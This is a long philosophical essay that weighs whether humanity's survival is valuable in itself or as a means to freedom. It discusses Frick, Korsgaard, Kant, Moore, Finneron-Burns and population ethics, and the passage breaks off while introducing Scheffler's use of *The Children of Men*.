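# Is the Survival of Humanity an End in Itself or a Means to Freedom?

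## What it means to value the survival of humanity

Moral philosophers disagree about why it matters that humanity survives. Some hold that humanity is worth preserving for its own sake, much as an old forest or a great cathedral is. Others hold that its survival matters only for what comes of it, such as good lives, discoveries and works of art, or the freedom of individual people. The disagreement often makes no practical difference, because both camps have reason to prevent a nuclear war or an engineered plague. It starts to matter when the only way to keep humanity safe is to restrict people's freedom.

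Suppose that people now alive had to choose between two futures for their descendants. In the first, the guarded world, a permanent authority watches everyone and controls every technology that could kill on a large scale. Nobody can vote it out or overthrow it. Its subjects have food and homes and are fairly content, and humanity will almost certainly last for as long as the Sun can support life. In the second, the free world, people govern themselves and invent what they like, and they may one day destroy themselves with one of their inventions. The choice depends partly on the odds of survival, but also on what makes survival worth having, which no estimate of the odds can settle.

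The deaths in an extinction do not fully explain why so many people think it would be uniquely terrible. Billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and too early, as Mogensen notes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*. But in that case, others will outlive them. Anyone who thinks this difference is important needs to explain why, and the existing explanations rely on distinctions between kinds of value.

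### Ends, means and conditions

Most people would say that money is good as a means and happiness is good for its own sake. Philosophers call the first kind of value instrumental and the second final. A thing with final value is valuable apart from what it leads to, and is also called "an end in itself". Many writers also use "intrinsic value" to mean final value, and the philosopher Christine Korsgaard set out to clear up the resulting confusion in *Two distinctions in goodness* (1983, reprinted as Korsgaard 1996).

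Korsgaard separates two questions about value. The first is where a thing's value comes from. Its value is intrinsic if it comes from the thing's own inner properties, and extrinsic if it comes from somewhere else. The second is whether people value the thing as an end or as a means. Answering one question does not settle the other. Her best-known example, which Tucker quotes in *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*, is a mink coat. People who want one would not trade it for a plastic parka that kept them warmer, and they might put it on a list of lifelong wishes next to travel or peace of mind, so they want it as an end. Yet nobody would care about coats at all if human beings did not feel the cold, so the coat's value is extrinsic even though people value it as an end.

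Immanuel Kant's view of happiness has the same structure, and it is closer to the case of humanity. Everyone wants happiness for its own sake, but Kant thought it good only in a person with a good will. He wrote that an impartial spectator could take no delight in the unbroken prosperity of someone without one. His main reason, as Langton explains in *Objective and Unconditioned Value* (2007), was that such a person does not deserve happiness. This makes the value of happiness conditional on a good will, but it does not make happiness a means to a good will. If we replace happiness with humanity and the good will with freedom, we get the view that humanity is worth preserving for its own sake, so long as people are free. A person can hold that view without contradiction, and without thinking of humanity as a means to freedom.

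Tucker thinks that examples like the coat fail because a thing has final value only if it does not get its value from the value of something else. The coat is supposedly good as an end because it is useful, and its usefulness is good because warmth is good. This relation is transitive, so the coat is good because warmth is good, which makes its value derivative. People's feelings for such objects are real, but Tucker calls this sentimental value.

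If that argument is sound, does it also sink the conditional view of humanity? Probably not. Tucker allows that one might make an exception for complex things that owe their value to the value of their own parts, and free people are parts of humanity in a way that warmth is no part of a coat. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, in *A Distinction in Value*, go further and count a thing's relations to its own parts among its internal properties. By that standard, a value that humanity has because its members do not oppress one another could even be intrinsic in the strict sense. (If the oppressor were a machine or an alien power, the same value would turn on a relation to something outside humanity and would be extrinsic. It could still be final.)

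Langton cautions that people can be devoted to something that has no value. A child, for example, may love a tattered teddy bear for its own sake although the bear is worth nothing. The fact that people care deeply about humanity's future therefore does not prove that humanity has final value.

### Moore's isolation test

The English philosopher G. E. Moore proposed testing whether a thing has value of its own by imagining it existing "in absolute isolation" and asking whether its existence would still be good, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002). He used this method against hedonism, the doctrine that only pleasure is good in itself. Hedonism implies that a universe containing only pleasure is better than one with slightly less pleasure but also knowledge, love and enjoyment of beauty, which Moore found absurd.

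To apply the test to humanity, we imagine a universe that contains human beings but nothing else that humanity might be good for. It has no god whose plan they serve, no animals that need their care and no successors to inherit their work. The humans in it talk, quarrel, raise children and make music. Most people would probably judge this universe better than an empty one, so humanity seems to pass the test.

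However, someone who thinks of survival as a means can easily reply that the imagined universe is full of conversation, affection and music, which are exactly what humanity is supposed to be good *for*. To isolate humanity from these as well, we have to remove them. Suppose we remove freedom first, leaving people who are content and guarded, then music and affection, and finally reason, until there are only human bodies that eat and breed. At some point, nearly everyone stops thinking it good that such a universe exists. People differ about where that point is, and it is decent evidence of what each person values.

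It is weaker evidence that humanity is a mere means. Moore also held that a whole can be worth far more than the sum of its parts, so a part that is worthless alone may still be essential to something very valuable. Freedom does no better than humanity when considered alone, since nobody can imagine freedom with no one to be free. Moore put freedom among the things that have no value in themselves, although he granted that perhaps nothing very good could exist in this world without it. Free human beings might be worth a great deal even if unfree humanity and freedom without people are both worth nothing.

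The test also misses any final value that depends on a thing's relations. One of the Stanford Encyclopedia's examples is the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation, which would be an ordinary pen if it were alone in a universe. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen discuss the suggestions that a wilderness has value because no human has touched it and that rare things have value because they are rare. If humans are the only creatures anywhere who can reason about right and wrong, that uniqueness may be part of what makes them worth preserving, and the isolation test would miss it.

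One may also doubt that anything can be good in Moore's free-standing way. Korsgaard (2025) argues in *Natural History of the Good Selections*, a manuscript from her current book, that everything good must be good *for* someone. Anyone who accepts this and thinks humanity's survival is good has to say whom it is good for, which might be future people or living people who care about what comes after them. On this view, humanity's survival could have no value beyond its value for those who benefit from it.

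The fact that nobody would be left to value anything after extinction does not show that extinction would be no loss. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen distinguish the features that make a thing valuable from whatever explains why those features make it valuable, and they draw a comparison with chess. Chess has legal moves because of human conventions, but whether a particular move is legal depends on the position on the board. Similarly, human caring may be the reason survival has value, even though what people care about is humanity's own character. On theories of this kind, people's actual attitudes can give a thing value even in circumstances where those attitudes would be different, which could include a world after extinction.

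### What has to survive

The dictionary definition of "humanity" is all living human beings, and in biology a species is extinct when its last member dies. In *‘Humanity’*, Elizabeth Finneron-Burns suspects that hardly anyone who worries about extinction has only this in mind, and she argues this using four imagined futures.

In the first case, a catastrophe leaves a handful of survivors, perhaps one man and one woman, who can meet their physical needs but cannot rebuild the population. A utilitarian who adds up well-being would prefer two decent lives to none. Finneron-Burns thinks most people would ask what the point was. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines humanity as Earth-originating intelligent life, so by his definition humanity would still exist. But he counts a small population living in misery as an existential catastrophe, a term that covers extinction and any other permanent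 loss of most of humanity's potential.

The second case is a virus that takes away people's ability to reason. The species carries on, but nobody has complex language, makes art or makes scientific discoveries any more. The third, "Hell on Earth", is a world in which every human life is wretched because of a climate catastrophe or a totalitarian world government. In the fourth, people transfer their minds to machines, with memories, skills, values and consciousness intact, and the machines continue human science and culture after the last human body is gone. Bostrom would call that survival. Toby Ord, another philosopher of existential risk, seems to agree, since he says his use of "humanity" should include any new kinds of moral agent that humans give rise to.

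Finneron-Burns proposes to define humanity as human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing, and on that definition humanity has ended in all four cases. The requirement of human bodies is the hardest part to defend, since a machine could do the science and enjoy the music. Drawing on Bernard Williams, she suggests that it may not matter from a cosmic point of view which species does these things, but it matters to human beings, who feel a kinship with their own kind.

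Three definitions of humanity give quite different verdicts on these cases and on the guarded world:

| Future | Members of the species *Homo sapiens* | Earth-originating intelligent life | Human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A last few survivors | Survives | Survives | Ended |
| A virus that removes reason | Survives | Ended | Ended |
| A wretched world under total rule | Survives | Survives | Ended |
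| Minds moved to machines | Ended | Survives | Ended |
| The guarded world | Survives | Survives | Depends on whether flourishing requires freedom |

The last cell raises a problem. If flourishing requires freedom, then the guarded world contains no humanity, and choosing it would not save humanity. A person who cares only about humanity's survival would have to reject it, just as a lover of liberty would, and the two would have nothing left to argue about. But their agreement would follow from the definition alone, without anyone having given either of them a reason. This is easy to overlook in Hell on Earth, where people are miserable as well as unfree. The subjects of the guarded world are reasonably content, so any doubt about the worth of their future has to come from their lack of freedom alone.

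Johann Frick argues that humanity has final value, and that this value gives people reason to keep humanity going in a flourishing state. Finneron-Burns points out that this leaves open whether humanity ends when it stops flourishing or continues but loses its value. Either way, she thinks Frick should accept that extinction would not be bad in Hell on Earth.

The two descriptions have different implications if the tyranny can fall. Extinction is ordinarily final. In *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?*, a discussion on the philosophy site Daily Nous, Émile Torres defined "terminal extinction" as a population that drops to zero, stays there forever and leaves no successors. If a world tyranny lasted for a century and then collapsed, a definition of humanity that includes flourishing would imply that humanity died out and then came back. It seems much more natural to say that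 humanity existed throughout, that its existence lost some or all of its value, and that the value returned. This description also gives a reason to keep people alive under a bad regime, since they may one day be rid of it. That reason disappears only under lock-in, a state of affairs that the people living in it can no longer change.

It is better, then, to count the people of the guarded world as humanity and to argue openly about what their survival is worth. However that argument turns out, Finneron-Burns is right that the good of humanity can conflict with the good of individual humans. If climate change threatens extinction, deep cuts in consumption might help humanity survive longer but make actual people worse off, conceivably to the point of suffering. She is not sure whether any value humanity has could outweigh that.

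### Three kinds of freedom

The word "unfree" needs as careful a definition as "humanity", because people can lose freedom in several ways, and a guarded world might not involve all of them.

Option-freedom is freedom measured by which options are open to a person. An authority that bans private ownership of DNA synthesisers removes one option that few people would ever have taken. If it also assigns everyone a job and a spouse, it removes thousands, including some of the most important.

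Non-domination is the freedom of not being subject to another's unchecked power, even power that is never used. A slave whose master is kind and never gives an order can do as he likes, but only as long as the master chooses to let him. He has plenty of option-freedom but is still dominated.

Autonomy means acting on principles one has given oneself. *Reassessing the foundation of Korsgaard’s approach to ethics* recounts Korsgaard's example of someone who lacks it, Harriet Smith from Jane Austen's *Emma*. Harriet lets Emma Woodhouse guide her instead of following principles of her own, though Emma has no legal power over her and does not confine her.

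A guardian that rarely interfered could leave its subjects nearly every option they want and let them live by their own principles. They would still be dominated, since nothing would stop it from changing its mind. A guardian that shaped its subjects' characters so that they never wished for anything dangerous would also take away their autonomy, and it might hardly need to forbid anything. In the free world, poverty also limits people's options and some people hold unchecked power over others, but its inhabitants keep the ability to change these conditions.

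People can want any of these freedoms both as a means and as an end. *Intrinsic values*, a teaching guide from the University of Hong Kong, says a person may desire freedom both for its own sake and as a means to happiness. Treating freedom as an end doesn't decide the choice between the two worlds, since other things may be ends too. William Frankena's list of things that philosophers have thought good in themselves, reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia, includes life, peace and security as well as freedom.

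### Four positions

In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) sorts views about extinction into three families. On equivalence views, extinction is bad only to the extent that the way it happens is bad, for instance because people die in pain. On further-loss views, humanity's absence afterwards is also a loss in its own right. On pro-extinctionist views, it would be better if humanity came to an end. The dispute over survival and freedom is mostly among people with further-loss views, who agree that something would be lost but disagree about what. They hold four main positions.

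The first view treats survival as an unconditional end, so humanity is worth preserving for its own sake in every circumstance, including misery and permanent tyranny. Someone who holds this view thinks there is always some reason to keep humanity in existence, but can accept that other reasons sometimes outweigh it. Philosophers call this a pro tanto reason.

The second view treats survival as a conditional end. Humanity is worth preserving for its own sake, but only while people are free, or flourishing, or meet some other standard. This is the position that Korsgaard's distinctions allow.

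On the third view, survival is a means to freedom. It matters that there are free individuals, and there can be none if there are no individuals. "Means" is a slightly awkward word here, because Langton reserves "instrumental value" for the value a thing has through its effects, and survival is a precondition of freedom, not a cause of it. This view is easy to confuse with a version of the second on which freedom is the condition, since on both, survival is worth nothing in a world that will never be free. They differ over what happens if humanity dies out and free beings of some other kind take its place. For someone who sees survival as a means to freedom, the replacements might do just as well, but someone who values humanity for its own sake while it is free would still have something to mourn.

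On the fourth position, survival is a means to other goods. Mogensen mentions the most common candidate, a greater number of flourishing lives, and other writers look to knowledge, art or moral progress. Freedom then matters to the extent that these goods depend on it. A guarded world with happy families, scientific research and art could in principle supply much of what people who hold this position want. Whether it could continue to do so for a million years, with nobody able to dismiss the guardian, is partly an empirical question.

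## Survival as an end in itself

The most familiar reason for keeping humanity going is that extinction would prevent an enormous number of happy lives. Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, rejects it. He thinks that adding happy lives often makes the world neither better nor worse, and that people should preserve humanity because humanity itself is valuable. His Argument from the Final Value of Humanity goes roughly like this:

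1. Humanity has final value.
2. Part of responding properly to a thing's final value is being disposed to preserve it.
3. So each generation has a pro tanto moral reason to keep humanity going.

Frick asks readers to grant the first premise and does not try to prove it. He reminds them that humans have complex language and rational thought, respond to moral reasons, make and enjoy art, music and science, and have a sense of history.

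Some philosophers would not grant this, including Korsgaard, who holds that everything good must be good for someone. In *The Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012) considered the idea that human existence has so much impersonal value that any future with people in it is better than any future without them, but he didn't find it very plausible. Frick's view doesn't require such a strong claim, and Scheffler later moved closer to Frick. According to *Why prevent human extinction?* (Fanciullo, 2024), Scheffler held by 2018 that the value of humanity itself gives people reasons to extend the chain of generations, whether or not they feel attached to it.

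One could also object that the capacities on Frick's list belong to individual people. Perhaps each person who reasons and makes music has final value, and "humanity" is just a word for all of them. The sense of history is harder to treat this way, because a history takes many generations. Frick imagines people living in separate generations, each starting from scratch with no knowledge that earlier ones existed. Finneron-Burns quotes him as saying that the species would survive but "a lot of what we mean by 'humanity' is lost". He therefore wants to preserve what generations inherit from earlier ones, as well as the species itself.

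### From valuing to preserving

Scheffler's account of valuing supports the premise that connects value with preservation. A person who is bored by chess can believe that chess is valuable without valuing it. To value it, in Scheffler's sense, she would also have to be open to certain emotions about it, feel that those emotions were deserved, and treat facts about chess as reasons to act.

Scheffler asks his audience to suppose that they will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He expects that most people would be dismayed. He thinks few would shrug because they wouldn't be there to see it, and few would weigh the end of all love and creativity against the end of all torture and oppression to decide whether the collision was good on balance. Scheffler infers that there is "something approaching a conceptual connection" between valuing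 a thing and wanting it to last. If a collector claimed to value a manuscript but did not care whether it burned, we would wonder what she meant.

This supports Frick, but Scheffler describes only people who already value something. Someone indifferent to humanity's future can agree with him and reply that humanity is like chess to her, something she can be indifferent to without making a mistake. To answer her, Frick has to say that her indifference is a mistake, because humanity's value requires a response that she fails to give.

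Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, gives a different explanation of why we have reason to preserve things. People become attached to things that form part of their lives, even things of roughly neutral value, and breaking those attachments hurts. If attachment were the full explanation, the reason to keep humanity going would depend on how much living people cared about it, and a generation that had stopped caring would have no such reason. Frick's argument is meant to apply to that generation too.

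In *Rescuing conservatism*, the political philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defends a bias towards keeping valuable things that already exist, even when something more valuable could replace them. It makes sense to value a laptop only until a better one comes along, but nobody cherishes a thing on those terms. Someone who cared only about the amount of value in the world would have nothing to regret when a fine old building was replaced by one at least as good.

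Cohen says that a person can value a thing beyond the amount of value in it, either as the particular valuable thing it is or because of its special relation to her. Human beings can value humanity in both ways. Cohen also thinks that people should accept some things as they are. A reviewer of his collection *Finding Oneself in the Other* notes that he does not treat the bias toward keeping existing valuable things as absolute, so a large enough improvement could justify a replacement.

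Cohen's bias matters most when someone proposes replacing humanity. Finneron-Burns cites Derek Shiller's argument that if artificial minds would live much better lives than humans, humanity should engineer its own extinction to free resources for them. Anyone who valued humanity only for its reasoning and art would find this argument hard to reject, since the machines might reason better and make more art. Cohen's bias gives people grounds to refuse even if the machines would live much better lives.

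Cohen's conservatism does not, however, favor survival over liberty. Courts, elections, free universities and the habit of arguing with one's rulers also exist, and many people cherish them. Cohen's conservative would object to a guardian that got rid of them to make the world safer, and even happier. A bias in favor of valuable things that already exist can't settle a conflict between two of them.

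Consequentialists, who judge acts by the value of their results, do not have to accept a special reason to preserve existing valuable things. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, points out that they can explain many of Cohen's cases by counting a thing's historical significance, like that of Lincoln's pen, as part of its final value. Sass grants that people may still feel a stronger reason to preserve historically significant things than to create more value of that kind. Because humanity has a very long history, the consequentialist's explanation and Cohen's usually lead to the same conclusion about it. They differ if the proposed successors are so much better that their value exceeds humanity's, including the value of its history.

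### Sphinxes, rhinos, languages and concerts

Valuing a work of art for its own sake involves wanting to preserve it. People who love the Great Sphinx of Giza want to protect it from wind and tourists, but they don't want a second one. Finneron-Burns suggests that its uniqueness may be part of what makes it so valuable.

The premise also applies to species. *Rarity and Endangerment* describes a zoo visitor, Maria, who admires a young rhino called Tukul. When the keeper tells her he is a Javan rhino, one of the last of his kind, she starts to think of him as precious as well as wonderful. Nothing about the animal has changed, but she now sees that his species could disappear with him. It would be strange for her to think this and not want the species to be saved.

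Languages are a closer parallel to humanity because they last only if new people take them up. Those who love a dying language want children to learn it, and they have good reason to pay for teachers and record the last speakers. Yet most people would be appalled by a law that forced families to speak it at home. The language is worth preserving, but its speakers have lives of their own, and nobody may use them merely to keep it alive. If humanity's value is like that of a language, it is a much better reason to persuade people to keep humanity going than to force them.

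Concerts are an exception to the premise. In a note to *On the survival of humanity*, Frick credits Korsgaard with pointing out that a person can value a concert properly without wanting it to go on and on. People savour a concert rather than cherish it as they would a person or a species. Frick therefore limits his claim to things that can survive for a long time if people look after them.

Humanity can certainly survive for a long time, but someone could still think that its history, like a performance, would be better with a good ending than if it dragged on. I doubt that this helps the case against survival very much. Even if human history ought to end at some point, nobody knows what a good ending would be, and a pandemic that killed everyone this century would just cut it short.

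### More rhinos and earlier jazz

In a 2002 article on becoming extinct, James Lenman raised two difficulties for the view that a valuable kind of thing should last as long as possible. If it is good that there are rhinos, why should it be better to have a hundred of them in each of ten centuries than a thousand in one century and none afterwards, when the total is the same? His other example is jazz. It is good that jazz exists, but nobody thinks it a pity that the sixteenth century had none. If its absence then was no loss, its absence from the twenty-sixth century may be no loss either.

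Lenman concluded that, from an impersonal standpoint, it does not matter whether humanity dies out sooner or later. In *Human Extinction and the Value of Our Efforts*, Trisel (2004) finds this conclusion convincing.

Frick replies that we can have reason to preserve a valuable thing without having reason to make more of it. He draws on T. M. Scanlon's distinction between values people should promote and values they should respect and protect. Someone who cherishes rhinos wants the species to survive. She need not want more rhinos, except as insurance, and having more now would not console her if the species later died out. The same reply applies to jazz. No one could protect jazz in the sixteenth century because it did not exist yet, but if it vanished in the twenty-sixth, people would have let a living tradition die.

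This answers Lenman only in part. It explains why people who live alongside a valuable thing have reason to keep it going, but it does not show that a spectator outside time should prefer a long history to a short and crowded one. Frick does not need to show this, because his conclusion is about the reasons each generation has from its own place in time.

Frick says that cherishing something does not commit a person to wanting more instances of it. Finneron-Burns asks what the instances are in the case of humanity. There can't be more than one humanity, since people on two planets would still make up one. There can be more humans, but if Frick means humans, then respecting their value is compatible with creating no more of them, and humanity would end when the last one died. Frick has told her that he does not intend this.

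Because humans die, she says, humanity can't be preserved like the Sphinx, which will last if people leave it alone and repair it now and then. Humanity is more like a forest. Anyone who wants a forest to last is committed to planting new trees in it, though not to planting other forests. It is unclear how many trees make a forest, or how many people make a humanity.

Frick can accept all this and keep his conclusion. A forester who plants saplings to preserve an old wood does not believe there should be as many trees as possible, and she can stop once the wood can renew itself. Likewise, a reason to have enough children to continue humanity is not a reason to have as many happy children as the planet can hold.

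Still, comparing a child to a sapling shows how much the argument demands. A sapling has no stake in why someone planted it, but a child will have her own life, which may go badly, and someone has to bear and raise her. Even those who believe, as the philosopher Hans Jonas did, that we have a duty to ensure humanity's existence must explain how that duty applies to people who do not want children.

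### How much the reason can justify

In *On the survival of humanity*, Frick wants to establish first that there are reasons to preserve humanity. He takes no stand in his notes on how weighty those reasons are, or on exactly what they are reasons to do. That is a sensible order of work, but it means that his argument cannot show that survival is worth a given loss of liberty. For all he says, the reasons might be strong enough to justify emergency rule, or they might justify little more than a larger budget for tracking asteroids.

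Frick also allows that other considerations can defeat this reason. If the next generations' lives would not be worth living, he writes, the reason "would presumably be outweighed or cancelled". If it is outweighed, it still counts in favour of humanity's survival even in such a future, which makes survival an unconditional end, whereas if it is cancelled, it no longer counts at all, and survival is only a conditional end. Frick leaves both possibilities open.

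Fanciullo argues that a long series of possible futures poses a problem for anyone who gives humanity a value beyond the welfare of its members. In the first future, every life is just barely not worth living, so extinction is presumably better. In the last, every life is just barely worth living, so survival is presumably better. From each future to the next, one life switches from slightly bad to slightly good. The problem is to say where in the series survival becomes better than extinction.

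For those who count only welfare, it is better for people to exist than for nobody to exist when the good in their lives exceeds the bad. The question is harder for those who also value humanity's existence in itself. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a future contains 1,000 lives, each worth either plus one or minus one, and that humanity's existence adds ten. With 496 good lives and 504 bad ones, welfare comes to minus eight, and humanity's value raises the total to plus two. It would then be better for all these people to exist than for nobody to exist, even though their lives contain more bad than good. One could avoid this by stipulating that humanity's value counts only when total welfare is above zero. But then improving a single life could add all ten points at once, and Fanciullo thinks any such restriction is arbitrary.

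The objection is strongest against someone who adds humanity's value and people's welfare into a single total. Frick talks about reasons, and he might decline to add the two. He would still need to say which futures are worth bringing about. Perhaps he should accept that humanity's value can make up for a small surplus of suffering. People often give up some welfare to preserve what they value, as when a poor town repairs its cathedral. But it is uncomfortable that the 504 people with bad lives would suffer for something that may do them no good.

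People in the guarded world have lives worth living, so someone who counts only welfare will prefer that world to extinction. Someone who thinks the lack of liberty makes that future worse, even if it makes nobody's life go worse, is adding another value to welfare, as Frick does, and will have to say how much weight that value has.

### Does flourishing require liberty?

Frick does not want a humanity that "grimly soldiers on", and Scheffler wants future generations to live in conditions that help them flourish. If those conditions include liberty, the argument from final value is partly an argument for free institutions.

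Whether the subjects flourish depends on what flourishing is. If it means health, affection and contentment, they have plenty of it. If it means using the capacities that Frick lists, they flourish only in part. They could talk, fall in love with ideas and write music. But to prevent engineered plagues, the guardian would have to stop some biological research and might have to hide published results. That would cut people off from some of what their ancestors learned, though less severely than Frick's generations that start from scratch. The subjects could also treat one another justly, but they could do nothing about the guardian if they came to think it was unjust.

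Some people probably do flourish under domination. Most people in history have lived under rulers they could not dismiss, and Shostakovich wrote some of his greatest symphonies under Stalin. If none of that counts as flourishing, humanity has scarcely flourished at all, and a medieval peasant's only reason of Frick's kind to keep humanity going was the hope of something better later. One could accept that conclusion, since something better did come for many people, but in the guarded world it never would.

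A more modest claim, that liberty is one of several parts of flourishing, seems easier to defend. Permanently losing liberty would then make humanity flourish less, but would not reduce it to bare survival. Frick's argument would give some reason to preserve humanity even under a guardian, and a stronger reason to preserve a free humanity.

### Humanity as the capacity to choose

Immanuel Kant used "humanity" in a sense much more closely tied to freedom. He meant each person's capacity to set their own ends through rational choice, whereas Frick means the group to which every person belongs. Kant held that people must always treat humanity, in themselves and in others, as an end and never merely as a means.

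In *Valuing Our Humanity*, Korsgaard (2021) restates the argument she drew from Kant in 1986. Rational beings cannot pursue an end unless they take it to be good. Most of their ends are things they happen to want, and wanting a thing does not give it intrinsic value. So when they treat these ends as good, they must be crediting themselves with the power to make things good by rationally choosing them, and in doing so they value themselves.

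Critics asked why the source of all value must itself be valuable. Korsgaard now answers that to value a person is normally to confer value on what that person chooses or cares about. Someone who pursues her own interests just because they are hers already values herself in this way. Critics also asked why that person could not value her own humanity and ignore everyone else's, which is a harder objection to answer.

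If Korsgaard is right about what valuing people involves, freedom is not a separate good to weigh against humanity. A guardian that kept everyone fed but disregarded what they chose would preserve the species and fail to value humanity in Kant's sense. This objection applies to a power that can override anyone's choices as it pleases, not to all coercion. Kant thought the state may use force to stop one person from interfering with another's freedom, and releasing a plague is about as serious an interference as there could be.

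However, a person who is prevented from acting on her choices keeps the capacity to make them. A prisoner can still set ends, even if she can pursue very few. The subjects of the guarded world would therefore still be ends in themselves, and the guardian's contempt for their choices would not lessen their worth. A Kantian should say that everyone in such a world is being wronged, not that it might as well be empty. The case would be different if the guardian drugged or bred its subjects until they could no longer set ends, since that would destroy the capacity that Kant tells people to respect.

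Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* suggests that respect for this capacity gives no one a reason to bring more people into existence. He describes humanity as an end that already exists and that people must never act against, rather than an end to be produced. Korsgaard's account of valuing suggests the same conclusion, because to value people is to give weight to their choices and interests, and someone who never exists has neither.

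Miller (2021), in *Kantian Approaches to Human Reproduction*, finds support in Kant's writings both for and against having children. Kant's account of duties is ambiguous on the question, his pessimistic remarks about human fate weigh against reproduction, and his hopes for human progress weigh in favour. Miller considers the case against reproduction strong but concludes that Kant did not support it systematically enough for it to count as his position.

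A Kantian can object to human extinction on behalf of people who are alive, which is a reply to anyone who still finds it odd to revere a capacity and not mind if it vanished from the universe. Many living people have ends that only later generations could complete or enjoy, and whoever wiped out humanity would thwart those ends as well as commit billions of murders. This reason depends on what living people choose, so it is much weaker if they all freely decide to have no children, as in Jonathan Glover's story of a generation that takes a drug that makes it infertile.

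A Kantian who thinks that even a peaceful, voluntary extinction would be a loss can adopt Frick's premise and value the species for its own sake while respecting the people in it. She would then have two ends, which could conflict. If too few people wanted children, she would have a reason to encourage them for the sake of the species, but she could not force them without failing to respect their choices.

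## Survival as a means to good lives, achievements and lasting projects

People who do not value the species for its own sake can still dread its extinction. Some think of the happy lives that nobody would get to live. Others care more about unfinished science and art, or fear that their own work would lose its point if no one came after them.

### The Argument from Additional Lives

The appeal to happy lives, which Frick rejects, is the most common argument for making extinction a global priority, as Beard and Kaczmarek (2020) explain in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*. Mogensen lists Gregory Kavka and Derek Parfit among the philosophers who have made it. In *On the survival of humanity*, Frick calls it the Argument from Additional Lives, and it goes roughly like this:

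1. Adding a happy life makes the world better, other things being equal.
2. The longer humanity survives, the more happy lives there will be.
3. So, other things being equal, the world is better the longer humanity survives.
4. People have a moral reason to make the world better, and therefore to keep humanity going.

The phrase "other things being equal" is there because a longer human history might make the world worse in some other way, for instance by causing more animal suffering.

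The philosopher Elliott Thornley imagines someone with $4,500 to give away. If she gives it to the Against Malaria Foundation, she will save a child who goes on to live another seventy good years. If she gives it to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, she will raise humanity's chance of surviving the century by one in ten quadrillion. If survival would lead to a hundred quadrillion good lives, the second donation adds ten lives in expectation, while the first saves one. The same reasoning could justify taking away a great deal of liberty for a tiny gain in safety, unless losing liberty made those future lives much worse.

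Anyone who simply adds up happiness must also accept that a vast population with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller one with excellent lives. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. He pictured the vast population as people who never suffer, "but all they have is muzak and potatoes", both of which a guardian could supply.

### Neutrality about happy people

People who resist the argument usually reject its first premise. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) quotes Jan Narveson's slogan that we are "in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". On this view, a couple who decide not to have a child have not made the world worse, even if the child would have been happy, and the same is true of a billion couples.

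Most people drawn to the view that we have no reason to create people just because they would be happy also think it bad to create a miserable person. Frick (2020), in *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry*, explains the difference by making our reasons to give people well-being conditional on their existence. Promises are similar, since someone who has made a promise has a reason to keep it, but nobody has a reason to make promises just to keep them. A forum post, *Against conditional beneficence*, fairly objects that if the suffering in a possible life can count against creating it, the flourishing should be able to count in favour, and Frick needs a reason for considering only the suffering.

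"Neutral" is also hard to define. If it means that adding a happy person leaves the world exactly as good as before, then adding someone with a welfare of 5 and adding him with a welfare of 6 are both exactly as good as not adding him. The two additions would then be equally good, which can't be right. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, avoids the problem by restricting neutrality to cases where no other outcome would be better for the added people. Another option is that the larger population is neither better than, worse than, nor exactly as good as the smaller one.

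This second option leads to a different problem, which Mogensen illustrates with two people:

| Outcome | Afryea's welfare | Beom-seok's welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Afryea alone | 5 | Never exists |
| Unequal pair | 6 | 1 |
| Equal pair | 5 | 5 |

The equal pair is better than the unequal pair, because it has more total welfare and shares it equally. But neutrality implies that the equal pair is no better than Afryea alone. So the unequal pair can't be better than Afryea alone, even though Afryea gains a unit of welfare and the only other change, the added life, is supposed to be neutral. The philosopher John Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy", because an added life can cancel out other changes in value.

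Someone who is neutral about happy lives might still hope to value survival for its science and art, or to value humanity for its own sake, as Frick does. Mogensen warns that billions of neutral lives could swallow that value too. (They could also swallow bad things, so a few wretched lives among many good ones need not make extinction preferable.)

Philosophers tend to find neutrality intuitive, but other people may not. Caviola and colleagues asked 157 Americans to imagine adding one person to a world of a million people whose lives were neither happy nor unhappy. On a scale from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), with 4 meaning equally good, the average answer was 5.06 for adding a blissfully happy person and 3.08 for adding a miserable one. A second experiment with 369 people gave similar results. In *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022*, the evaluator Stijn Bruers has only weak confidence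 in the finding, because he expects people's answers to depend on which populations they can choose between. Also, the happy person in the experiments had a life of perfect bliss, but the Argument from Additional Lives needs ordinary happy lives to count as well.

### Science, art and justice

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit describes another view, on which the most important things are the sciences, the arts and moral progress towards a just worldwide community, which Henry Sidgwick called the "ideal goods". On this view, extinction would be terrible because it would cut all of them short, and because the highest achievements are probably still to come.

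That last claim is debatable, since perhaps nobody will ever surpass Shakespeare or Bach. Mogensen notes that Parfit seems to judge a history by its single highest achievement, in which case further centuries add nothing if the peak has already passed. We do not always judge a career by adding up all its achievements, though that may seem a more natural approach. Mogensen thinks Francis Ford Coppola's career might have been a greater achievement if he had stopped making films soon after *Apocalypse Now* in 1979 and made wine instead. If a civilisation is like a career, a long mediocre period could make its history worse, even if everyone living then was comfortable.

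The philosopher Thomas Hurka suggests that the first ascent of a mountain or the first proof of a theorem is worth the most, and that repetitions are worth less and less. If so, a long-lived humanity would eventually have few valuable achievements left, unless the supply of new ones is very large.

Justice is an exception to this pattern, because a just society is still worth keeping after people have achieved it. Its thousandth year is not less valuable because it resembles the first. Justice is also the ideal good that would be hardest to secure in the guarded world. If justice requires that rulers answer to the people they rule, a world with a permanent guardian cannot be just.

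### Projects that need successors

Scheffler's asteroid strikes thirty days after a person's own death and may kill that person's children and friends, so dismay at the collision might just be grief for them. To remove this complication, Scheffler borrows the plot of P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which humans have become infertile and no one has been born for twenty-five years. In this case, everyone lives out a normal lifespan before humanity dies out.

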